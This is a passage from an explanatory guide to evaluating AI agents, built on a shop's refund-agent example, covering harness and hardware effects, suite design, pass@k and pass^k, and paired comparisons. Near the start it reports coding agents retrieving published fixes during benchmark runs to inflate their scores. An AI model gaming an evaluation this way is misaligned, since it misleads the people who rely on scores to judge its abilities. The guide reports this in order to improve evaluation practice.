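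These precautions can lower scores considerably. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that agents downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sealed the git history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

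Cursor also found that Opus had retrieved the repair in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. Since the score fell by only 14 points when retrieval became harder, the model could probably have solved many of those problems unaided, but the original score didn't show which ones. Some of the fall may have come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Shared environments can lower scores too. If two trials of the kettle task run at once on the same records, the second agent may find that the first has already refunded the kettle and correctly refuse to refund it again. If the trials share a machine that runs short of memory, several can fail for that one reason, even though the agent appears to have failed repeatedly. The shop also has to reset anything besides the order records that the agent can change, such as a test email account.

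### Why the score belongs to the model and the agent harness

The agent harness determines which tools the model has, how it receives their results, and what happens when the conversation grows too long. CAIS ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
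| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The nano model trails the full one by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex, so a buyer deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. It notes that on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in the Claude Code harness than in a standard one, while six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. A single comparison like this can't show how much of the difference would have appeared between two runs of the same set-up.

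Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent), then repeated runs with nothing changed as a control. On 45 hard SWE-bench problems, switching harness changed the result on a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did repeating a run in the same harness. No harness was consistently best.

Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of problems, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems. Cost also varied, with one model costing three to four times as much in its most expensive harness as in its cheapest.

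Two benchmarks from November 2026 also differ on how much the harness affects scores. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses on office tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. Part of any such gap is chance, since the best and worst of five scores will differ even if the harnesses are equally good. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the gap was at most 2.3 points for seven of nine models, close to the variation between repeated runs.

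The evidence supports reporting the harness with every score, but not applying a standard correction for its effect. If the shop is choosing a model, it should test each candidate in the harness its customers will use. If it is choosing a harness, it should rerun the old one alongside the new one to see how much the score varies between runs when nothing has changed.

### Hardware and time limits

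The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic measured this effect in 2026, after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ranking. Each trial ran in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container if it exceeded the recommended resources even briefly, while the official set-up was less strict.

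Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks, under six different resource limits. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that made some tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could install large packages and run memory-intensive programs. In one statistics task, some models started by installing a standard set of data-analysis tools, which, under a tight limit, used up the memory before they had written any of the solution.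 Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten trials each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a certain amount of memory and shutting it down only when it reaches a higher limit. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

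Time limits can also affect results, because a correct solution counts as a failure if slow responses push it past the limit. Anthropic gives no figure for this effect. It noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when demand was high, but it didn't measure this formally. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task and published that limit along with the memory and processors it used.

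Teams also have to decide how to handle trials that break. Liu and Han scored trials that ran out of time or steps like any others, so most of them were failures, but excluded trials lost to infrastructure faults. This rule is sensible for the shop too, provided it reports how many trials it excluded. Sometimes whole tasks are left out. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties.

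### Checking a step along the way

Some tests look at what the agent did during the trial. Suppose the shop moves its policy into a help centre and gives the agent a search tool. To test whether the agent searches when it should, the grader can look for the tool's name in the transcript:

```python
def grade(transcript, should_search):
    searched = any(call.name == "search_policy"
                   for call in transcript.tool_calls)
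    return searched == should_search
```

The staff set `should_search` to true for "Can I return a kettle I've already used?" and to false for "Thanks, that's everything". Without the second kind of task, an agent that searched before every reply would get full marks. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in Claude, and tested it on questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval.

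A check like this helps find the cause of a failure. If the agent misstates the returns policy, the shop can see whether the agent never searched or searched and misread the result. The check is also useful when the step itself matters, such as confirming the customer's identity. The grader should then also check the order of the steps, since confirming identity after the refund is too late.

The same check can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. A customer might ask two questions about returns, and the agent might answer the second from the page it found for the first. A grader that required a new search would mark this as a failure. Requiring a full sequence of tool calls is riskier still, and Anthropic found that it made tests too brittle. The optional "action matching" check in τ²-bench requires every call in a reference solution to appear somewhere in the transcript. Barres and colleagues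 left this check out for the telephone company and graded only the final state.

Calling the tool also doesn't show that the agent used what it found. The code above would pass an agent that searched the help centre, ignored the page and invented a policy. The shop should therefore grade the answer separately and use the search check only to help explain failures, unless the search is compulsory.

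The shop can sometimes enforce a compulsory step by building the rule into the tool. *τ-bench* does this for some of its policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. A refund tool that wouldn't run until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity would protect real customers as well as test ones.

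## What does grouping evals into a suite add?

The kettle task shows whether the shop's agent can refund one damaged item. The shop needs to keep many tasks and run them together to find out whether the agent is good at refunds in general, or whether last week's change to its instructions did any harm. Practitioners call such a set of tasks a *suite*.

### A suite for the shop

Suppose the shop writes 200 tasks in four groups of 50: cancellations, refunds, general questions, and cases that the agent should hand to a person, such as a customer who got an electric shock from the kettle. The staff then rewrite the agent's instructions so that it hands over difficult cases more readily, and they run both versions on every task.

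| Group | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 46 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Refunds | 40 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Questions | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Cases for a person | 27 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Total | 160 of 200 (80%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

A team that looked only at the total would release the new version, but the group scores give a reason to wait. The agent handles nine more of the cases that need a person but seven fewer of the refunds. When the staff read the failed refund transcripts, they find that the agent has started handing simple requests, like the one about the cracked kettle, to a person. The other two groups each changed by one task, which could easily be chance.

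The total also depends on how many tasks of each type the shop happened to write. Suppose 50 per cent of its real customers ask questions, 25 per cent want to cancel, 20 per cent want a refund and 5 per cent need a person. If the groups are weighted in those proportions, the old version scores 88.7 per cent and the new one 88.3, so the improvement disappears. Public rankings also depend on a choice of weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of model ability that weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25 per cent each. A buyer who needs a model only for coding would want different weights.

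LangChain, which makes software for building agents, groups its evals to get more detail than a single score gives without having to look at individual runs. Its *How we build evals for Deep Agents* recommends grouping tasks by what they test rather than where they came from. Two of the task sources are public benchmarks, but one tests finding information and the other tests using tools, so an "external benchmarks" group would have mixed two unrelated abilities. LangChain also excludes from its model scores any test that every model passes, such as whether the software delivers the instructions to the model. Those tests are worth running, but they would add the same points to every model's score.

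### Measuring progress and catching breakage

A suite can show whether an agent is getting better at something difficult and whether a change has broken something that used to work. Anthropic calls tasks for the first purpose *capability evals* and tasks for the second *regression evals*. Capability evals should start with a low pass rate, because a team can't see progress on tasks its agent already passes. Regression evals should keep a pass rate close to 100 per cent.

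The same score can therefore be good in one group and bad in another. A pass rate of 72 per cent on the cases for a person is a clear improvement for the shop, but if the pass rate on cancellations fell to 72 per cent, the staff should stop the release. Some teams put the two kinds of group in separate suites. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one suite to measure the quality of its editing agent and another to catch regressions.

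Tasks move from one kind to the other as the agent improves. Once the agent reliably hands over customers who report an electric shock, that task can no longer show improvement, but the shop still wants to know if a later change breaks it. Anthropic describes such tasks as "graduating" to the regression suite. It gives no threshold, but a single pass is too little evidence. An agent that passes a task 80 per cent of the time will pass three trials in a row about half the time, so a task moved after three passes would soon fail and look like a regression.

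Moving tasks also changes the scores. If the shop moves 20 of the 36 tasks that its new version passes, the agent passes 16 of the remaining 30. The group's pass rate drops from 72 to 53 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed. To compare versions fairly, the shop should record which tasks each score covers and rerun the old version on the revised set.

### Where tasks come from

Anthropic advises teams to begin with the checks they already do by hand before a release. If the product is live, the team can find more cases in the bug tracker and support queue, and can start with the failures that hurt customers most. Suppose a customer complains that she asked for a refund to her card but received store credit. The staff recreate her order in the test records, copy her message, and write down the refund she should have received.

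When a complaint comes from the end of a long conversation, the test often doesn't need the whole conversation. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to common questions, gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong returns policy in the fourth exchange. It suggests first asking the bot about the returns period in a single message. If the bot still gets the answer wrong, the earlier conversation wasn't the cause, and the single-message test is cheaper to run.

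Evals also come from the team's own use of the product. LangChain's staff use its agents every day and treat each error as a possible eval. They also adapt tasks from public benchmarks and write some by hand.

A team with few users can have a language model invent requests. Rechat, the company behind the assistant Lucy, had a model write 50 pairs of requests to test whether Lucy could create and find contacts. Husain and Shankar warn that simply asking a model for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. They recommend listing the ways requests differ and combining them. The shop might list three problems (damaged, late or wrong item), two moods (calm or angry) and two dates (inside or outside the 30-day limit), which gives 12 combinations. The staff write some combinations themselves, a model adds more, and a second prompt turns each into a customer's message.

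Invented requests can expose a fault but can't show how often real customers meet it. Complaints leave out mistakes that customers don't notice or don't mind. A customer who gets a refund six weeks after delivery, against the shop's policy, is unlikely to complain, so the shop has to add such cases to the suite deliberately.

### How many tasks to start with

Anthropic finds that teams put off building evals because they think they need hundreds of tasks. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. If new instructions raise an agent's score from 12 passes out of 30 to 24, 30 tasks are enough to show the improvement. Later changes have smaller effects, and a rise from 24 to 25 would mean very little, so a mature product needs more tasks.

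Suites tend to grow as the team adds tests for newly discovered failures. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar write that sets for repeated use often reach 100 or more examples. They base the size on coverage. Each important workflow and each known failure should have a test, and the set should remain cheap enough to run often.

LangChain warns against adding hundreds of tests blindly. It argues that developers change an agent until its evals pass, so each test influences how the agent behaves, and a test for something customers don't care about can make the product worse. For example, if the shop's suite required an apology in every reply, the agent might end up apologising to people who ask about delivery times.

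### Testing both directions

The same pressure makes one-sided tests risky, so Anthropic's web-search evals for Claude also include questions that need no search. Anthropic keeps adding examples to these evals as new problems appear.

In the shop's suite, every task in the fourth group requires a handover, so an agent that passed every customer to a person would score 50 out of 50 there. The same agent would fail nearly all the tasks in the other three groups. The staff discovered the fault in the new version from its results in those groups.

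Refunds need the same balance within their own group. If all 50 customers were entitled to a refund, an agent that approved every request could get full marks. With 25 customers who should get a refund and 25 who shouldn't, that agent scores 50 per cent, and so does one that refuses everyone. The staff should report the two halves separately, since a single figure of 50 per cent wouldn't show which mistake the agent was making.

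### When a suite becomes too easy

A suite is *saturated* when the system passes nearly every solvable task. Its scores can then reveal regressions but no further progress. Benchmarks can approach this point quickly, as Humanity's Last Exam shows.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 difficult questions in over a hundred subjects, because leading models already scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, an older and widely used test of academic knowledge. The best score on the full set was 8.0 per cent, by OpenAI's o1. Scores were low partly because Phan and colleagues had tried each question on several leading models before accepting it, and rejected those the models could answer. They cautioned that small differences between scores so close to zero are weak evidence of progress, so a suite can be too hard to be informative as well as too easy.

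In November 2026, less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model used tools, while Phan and colleagues describe none in their tests, so tools may account for some of the rise. The exam still separates the leading models, with GPT-6 Astra at 57.2 per cent on the same page, but most of the original room for improvement has gone. There is now also HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions.

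When a model already passes most of the tests in a suite, a large improvement may raise its score only slightly. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because the company's coding evals allowed only one attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. It then built evals in which the model worked as an agent, and these showed the progress much more clearly.

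People who maintain benchmarks respond by replacing the tasks, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced τ²-bench's telephone-company tasks in its index with harder banking tasks from τ³-bench. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added questions about long professional documents. It had delayed that update to keep the index stable while several major models came out.

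A product team has more freedom, because it only needs to compare versions of its own agent. If the shop's agent passes 48 of the 50 handover cases, the staff should first read the two failures, since the tasks may be faulty. They can then move the cases it passes reliably to the regression suite and look for harder ones in recent conversations, such as a customer who mentions the electric shock only in passing. If they can't find or invent any that the agent fails, handovers probably need less of their attention.

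Husain and Shankar write that a team passing all its evals is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70 per cent pass rate may be more meaningful. This is good advice for capability evals, but it would be odd for a regression suite, where a 70 per cent pass rate would mean that almost a third of the old features had broken. Their own examples allow for this difference, since they would keep running a cheap code check on every change even if it always passes, but would retire an expensive LLM judge that always passes or run it less often.

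### When to run a suite, and what it costs

Husain and Shankar weigh three things when deciding how often to run an eval: its cost, whether it still finds failures, and how much damage those failures would do. Applied to the shop, their approach might give this schedule:

| Part of the suite | When to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks on cancellations and refunds | Every change | Cheap, and these features must keep working |
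| LLM judge on the clarity of answers | Every night | Costs more, but still finds failures |
| Costly judge on leaks of customers' private data, which always passes | Before each release | Rarely finds anything, but a leak would be serious |
| LLM judge on the style of greetings | Rarely or never | A failure does little harm |

Even when code does the grading, the agent still has to run, and that can cost more than the grading. Companies charge for models by the token, a short piece of text. Suppose each trial uses 30,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The input is large because the model rereads the conversation at every step. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one trial costs 32 cents. Three trials of all 200 tasks cost $192, not counting the simulated customer and any judges. Many companies can afford one run a night, but a run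 for each of 20 changes a day would cost nearly $4,000. The discount for text that the model has recently read could cut the bill by more than half, and a cheaper model would cut it further. LangChain labels its evals by category so that developers can run only the groups that a change is likely to affect.

The other time to run the whole suite is when a new model comes out. Anthropic writes that teams without evals then face weeks of testing, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in quick upgrades, but a stored suite clearly saves the work of inventing new tests each time. The same run can compare speed and cost. LangChain first checks which models are accurate enough and only then compares their efficiency. In its example, two agents would both pass an eval that checks only accuracy, because they correctly report the time and weather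 where the user lives, but one takes four steps and 8 seconds and the other takes six steps and 14 seconds.

### Who looks after it

Staff time often costs more than tokens. Husain and Shankar say they spent 60 to 80 per cent of development time on their projects on error analysis and evaluation, mostly on understanding failures. They are consultants who specialise in evals, so other teams may spend less. Husain and Shankar also expect each LLM judge to need weekly maintenance.

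Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work. The most effective was to have a dedicated team own the shared software, while product teams and experts in each field wrote most of the tasks and ran the evals themselves. Anthropic also encourages salespeople and customer-support managers to contribute tasks, because they know what users need. LangChain doesn't divide the work this way, but stores every run where the whole team can see it and attaches a note to each eval explaining what it measures, so that anyone can investigate a failure or question whether the eval is still worthwhile.

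At the shop, one developer could maintain the eval harness while the support staff write the tasks. Someone also has to keep the pass criteria correct. If the shop shortens its limit for reporting damage from 30 days to 14, every task in which a customer reports damage after 20 days has the wrong criterion, so an agent that follows the new policy will fail and one that still follows the old policy will pass. The person who changes the policy should update the affected tasks at the same time, which is much easier if each task is labeled with the rule it tests.

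## What does a pass rate mean when results vary between runs?

Suppose the shop runs the kettle task ten times with the same records, instructions and tools, using the version in which the customer writes only that her kettle arrived broken. The agent passes seven trials. In the other three, it refunds the whole £62 order or gives store credit. A team that ran the task only once would have recorded a pass or a fail and learned little about how often the agent gets it right.

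### Why the same agent passes and then fails

Much of the variation comes from how a language model generates text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If "card" has a probability of 80 per cent and "store" has 20 per cent, about one trial in five will draw "store" and move towards store credit. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different tool call and a different outcome.

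The rest of the test varies too. The simulated customer may mention store credit in one trial and not in another, a slow tool may time out, and an LLM judge can give the same transcript different grades. *MM-ToolSandBox* measured the judge's variation separately for GPT-5.4. The success rate had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1.21 points when whole trials were repeated, and 0.95 points when a fixed set of transcripts was regraded. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the judge's variation was clearly not negligible.

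### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Companies that run models process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

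In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on the same programming task from Django, a popular tool for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical in both trials. Then one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first case, the agent searched a single file and went on to insert its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

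Bjarnason and colleagues compared temperature 0 with the recommended setting in six pairings of model and harness. In all six, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting, although ten runs per setting give only a rough measure of variation.

Changing the temperature can also change how good the agent is. In one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at 0. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if the live agent uses the recommended setting, a test at 0 measures a different system. Testers often can't choose the temperature anyway. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, don't let users set it.

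### How to calculate pass@k and pass^k

Teams can't switch off this variation, so they run several trials and describe the results with two measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials of a task passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* pass. When *k* is 1, both equal the average pass rate.

A team can estimate both from *m* trials of a task, of which *c* passed:

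pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and it is zero if *n* is smaller than *k*. Of all the groups of *k* trials that the team could pick from the *m* it ran, the formulas give the share with at least one pass and the share with only passes.

For the kettle task, *m* is 10 and *c* is 7. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten. Only one of those groups has no passes, so pass@3, the chance that the agent gets the refund right at least once in three attempts, is 119 ÷ 120, or 99 per cent. The seven passes form 35 groups of three, so pass^3, the chance that it gets all three right, is 35 ÷ 120, or 29 per cent.

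Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that cubing the observed pass rate overestimates, on average, the chance that three runs will all pass, because it effectively allows the same successful trial to be counted more than once. With an observed pass rate of 70 per cent, this calculation gives 34 per cent.

Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25 per cent, and a team estimates it from two trials. Both trials pass a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and neither passes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed pass rate gives 100, 25 and 0 per cent in those cases. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 37.5 per cent, which is too high. The formula gives 100, 0 and 0 per cent, for a weighted average of 25 per cent, the true value.

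### Why the average pass rate isn't enough

Two agents can have the same pass rate and behave very differently:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Half the tasks always pass, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent in the top row can pass any of the tasks, but none of them reliably. The agent in the bottom row gets the same result on a given task every time. Its developers should look at the tasks it always fails, because the agent may lack a tool or need clearer instructions, or the tasks themselves may be faulty. Anthropic warns that when a leading model passes none of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task.

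The table also shows why a team must calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging. Cubing the overall pass rate of 50 per cent would give a pass^3 of 12.5 per cent for both agents, which is far too low for the predictable one.

### Which measure to use

Pass@k suits tasks where several attempts are acceptable and there is a way to identify a good one. A programmer might ask an agent for five versions of a bug fix, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes. The shop can't handle refunds this way, because if the first attempt sends the customer £62, a correct second attempt doesn't recover the extra £24.

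Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time. It is a good measure of whether the shop's agent treats identical requests alike, but it doesn't measure the share of customers who get the right result. If all the tasks are equally common, both agents in the table serve half of the shop's customers correctly, as pass@1 shows. The shop needs pass@1 to estimate how many refunds will go wrong, and pass^k to find out whether mistakes can happen on any request or only on certain ones.

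How much inconsistency is tolerable depends on whether a person reviews the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. If the shop's staff approve each refund, they can catch the £62 mistake before any money moves.

Teams can also report pass@k by accident. Suppose the shop reruns every failed task once, in case the failure was bad luck, and counts any new passes. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing each task would score 75 per cent on average, which is its pass@2. Reruns are useful for investigating a failure, but if they count towards pass@1, repeats of the tasks that passed have to count too.

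### The 60,000-trial study

The Django example comes from an experiment on run-to-run variation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming) and Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trials and 1.88 million tool calls.

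Most published scores come from a single run, so the study measured how much a score could depend on which run a team published. Within each set-up, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent at its recommended temperature. Such gaps are as large as many of the improvements developers announce, which matters when a team compares two versions of an agent.

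The results for individual tasks varied much more than the totals. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 per cent, a pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 of 15.5 per cent. Subtracting these figures shows what would happen, on average, in five attempts at each task:

| Agent | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
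| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

If DeepSWE-preview's chance of success had been 34.4 per cent on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88 per cent and its pass^5 0.5 per cent. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others.

A harness can affect how consistently a model solves tasks as well as its average pass rate. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 63.8 per cent of tasks in nano-agent but 35.4 per cent in R2E-Gym. With five attempts per task in R2E-Gym, it solved about 60 per cent. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks in R2E-Gym, but not consistently.

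All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they are weaker than today's best. The study therefore can't show how much the leading models vary.

### Are stronger models more consistent?

Later measurements show that leading models still vary a good deal. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined five public runs of each of five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Their figures imply these counts:

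| Model | Passed in the first run | Passed in every run | Passed in some runs | Passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 | 18 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 | 28 | 30 |

In the first run, Fable 5.1 passed nine more tasks than Opus 5, but each model had only 22 tasks that it passed in every run. The runs came from a public ranking, so the harnesses and settings may have differed. The table is therefore better evidence that all five agents' results vary between runs than that one model is more consistent than another.

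*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) covers the work closest to the shop's, including refunds and order changes. It reports results for 18 models, each run 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5 per cent and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had 57.4 per cent. Their pass^20 scores were 47.5 and 17.6 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 9 points on one attempt to 30 when the agent had to succeed every time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent in all 20 trials.

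Extra training can make a model more consistent without teaching it to do much that is new. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks of this kind. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points across all five business areas, but its pass@20 hardly changed, so the model mostly became more dependable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a stronger model, Sol, replaced a weaker one, Luna, in diagnosing faults in computer systems. The share of cases solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some attempts but not all fell from 32–36 per cent to 7–8 per cent.

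Other results are less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem, so their choice of approach varies more. Sediqin and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's results varied on fewer tasks than Opus 5's in Terminal-Bench, but on more tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. A team that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that the new one will be more consistent.

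A total score can stay steady even when individual test results vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming test cases, and the model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100. But only 15 cases passed the formal checks every time, and one failed every time. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the total.

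### How many trials show that a task is reliable?

Some of the tasks that passed in every run would fail at least once if they were run more times, since an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row. For the same reason, a pass^5 score can't be compared with a pass^20 score.

Even the amount of variation can change when a team measures it again. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and the result varied on about a quarter of them. When they repeated the experiment on 50 of those tasks, the result varied on 23, although they would have expected about 13.

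The shop can start with a few trials of every task, then run more trials of the tasks where a mistake would be expensive. For the kettle task, it should also read the three failed transcripts. Refunding the whole order and giving store credit are different mistakes, and a pass rate of 70 per cent doesn't show which one the agent makes more often.

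## How can you tell whether a new version is better?

Suppose the shop has replaced some of its easier tasks with harder ones, keeping the suite at 200 tasks. The current version of the agent tries each task once and passes 140, or 70 per cent. The staff rewrite its instructions, and the new version, also trying each task once, passes 150, or 75 per cent. The 5-point gain could be due to better instructions or to chance.

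### How far off a pass rate can be

The shop's customers will send requests that aren't in the suite. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the tasks in an eval as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. The score is an estimate of the agent's true pass rate over the whole collection. Another sample of 200 tasks would give a somewhat different score.

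The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and call the true pass rate *p*. A pass is then 1 − *p* above the average and a failure is *p* below it. The variance is the average squared distance, *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, so:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

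The true rate is unknown, so we use the observed rate to estimate the standard error. For the new version, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or 3.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 69 to 81 per cent. The old version's interval is 64 to 76 per cent.

To compare the versions, the shop needs an interval for the gain itself. If each version had attempted a separate sample of tasks, the variances would add, giving a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval of −3.7 to +13.7, so the new version could be almost 4 points worse.

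These intervals account only for chance in the choice of tasks. The shop's staff wrote many of the tasks from complaints, so the intervals estimate how the agent would do on more tasks written the same way, which may differ from ordinary requests.

### Comparing the versions task by task

The two versions actually attempted the same tasks, so the shop can match up the results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
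|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 132 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 42 |

The new version fixed 18 tasks and broke 8. The other 174 had the same result both times.

This *paired* comparison is more precise because neither version can benefit from an easier set of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to giving two students the same exam. If one student scored 60 per cent last year and another scored 50 per cent this year, last year's questions may have been easier. The 10-point difference means more if both students answered the same questions.

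For the paired interval, each fixed task counts as +1, each broken task as −1 and the rest as 0. The average is 10 ÷ 200, the same 5-point gain as before. The average of the squares is 26 ÷ 200, or 0.13, and subtracting the square of the gain leaves a variance of 0.1275. The standard error is √(0.1275 ÷ 200), or 2.5 points, so the interval is about 0.0 to +10.0. Its lower end is 0.05 points before rounding, so it just excludes zero.

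To get the extra precision, the team only has to keep the result for each task. When only the totals are available, as with most published scores, the team can use Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. It says that the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For the shop, that would be about 3.2 points. The true figure is lower, probably because two versions of one agent are more alike than two different models.

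Pairing also requires testing both versions under the same conditions. Jarmak discarded a planned comparison after finding that one system would receive an altered copy of the code while the other received the original, which made the tasks different even though they had the same names.

### Why an exact test disagrees

The usual test for paired pass/fail results is McNemar's test (1947). It uses only the 26 tasks whose result changed. If the new instructions made no overall difference, each of those tasks would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability that 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, in either direction, which is about 0.076.

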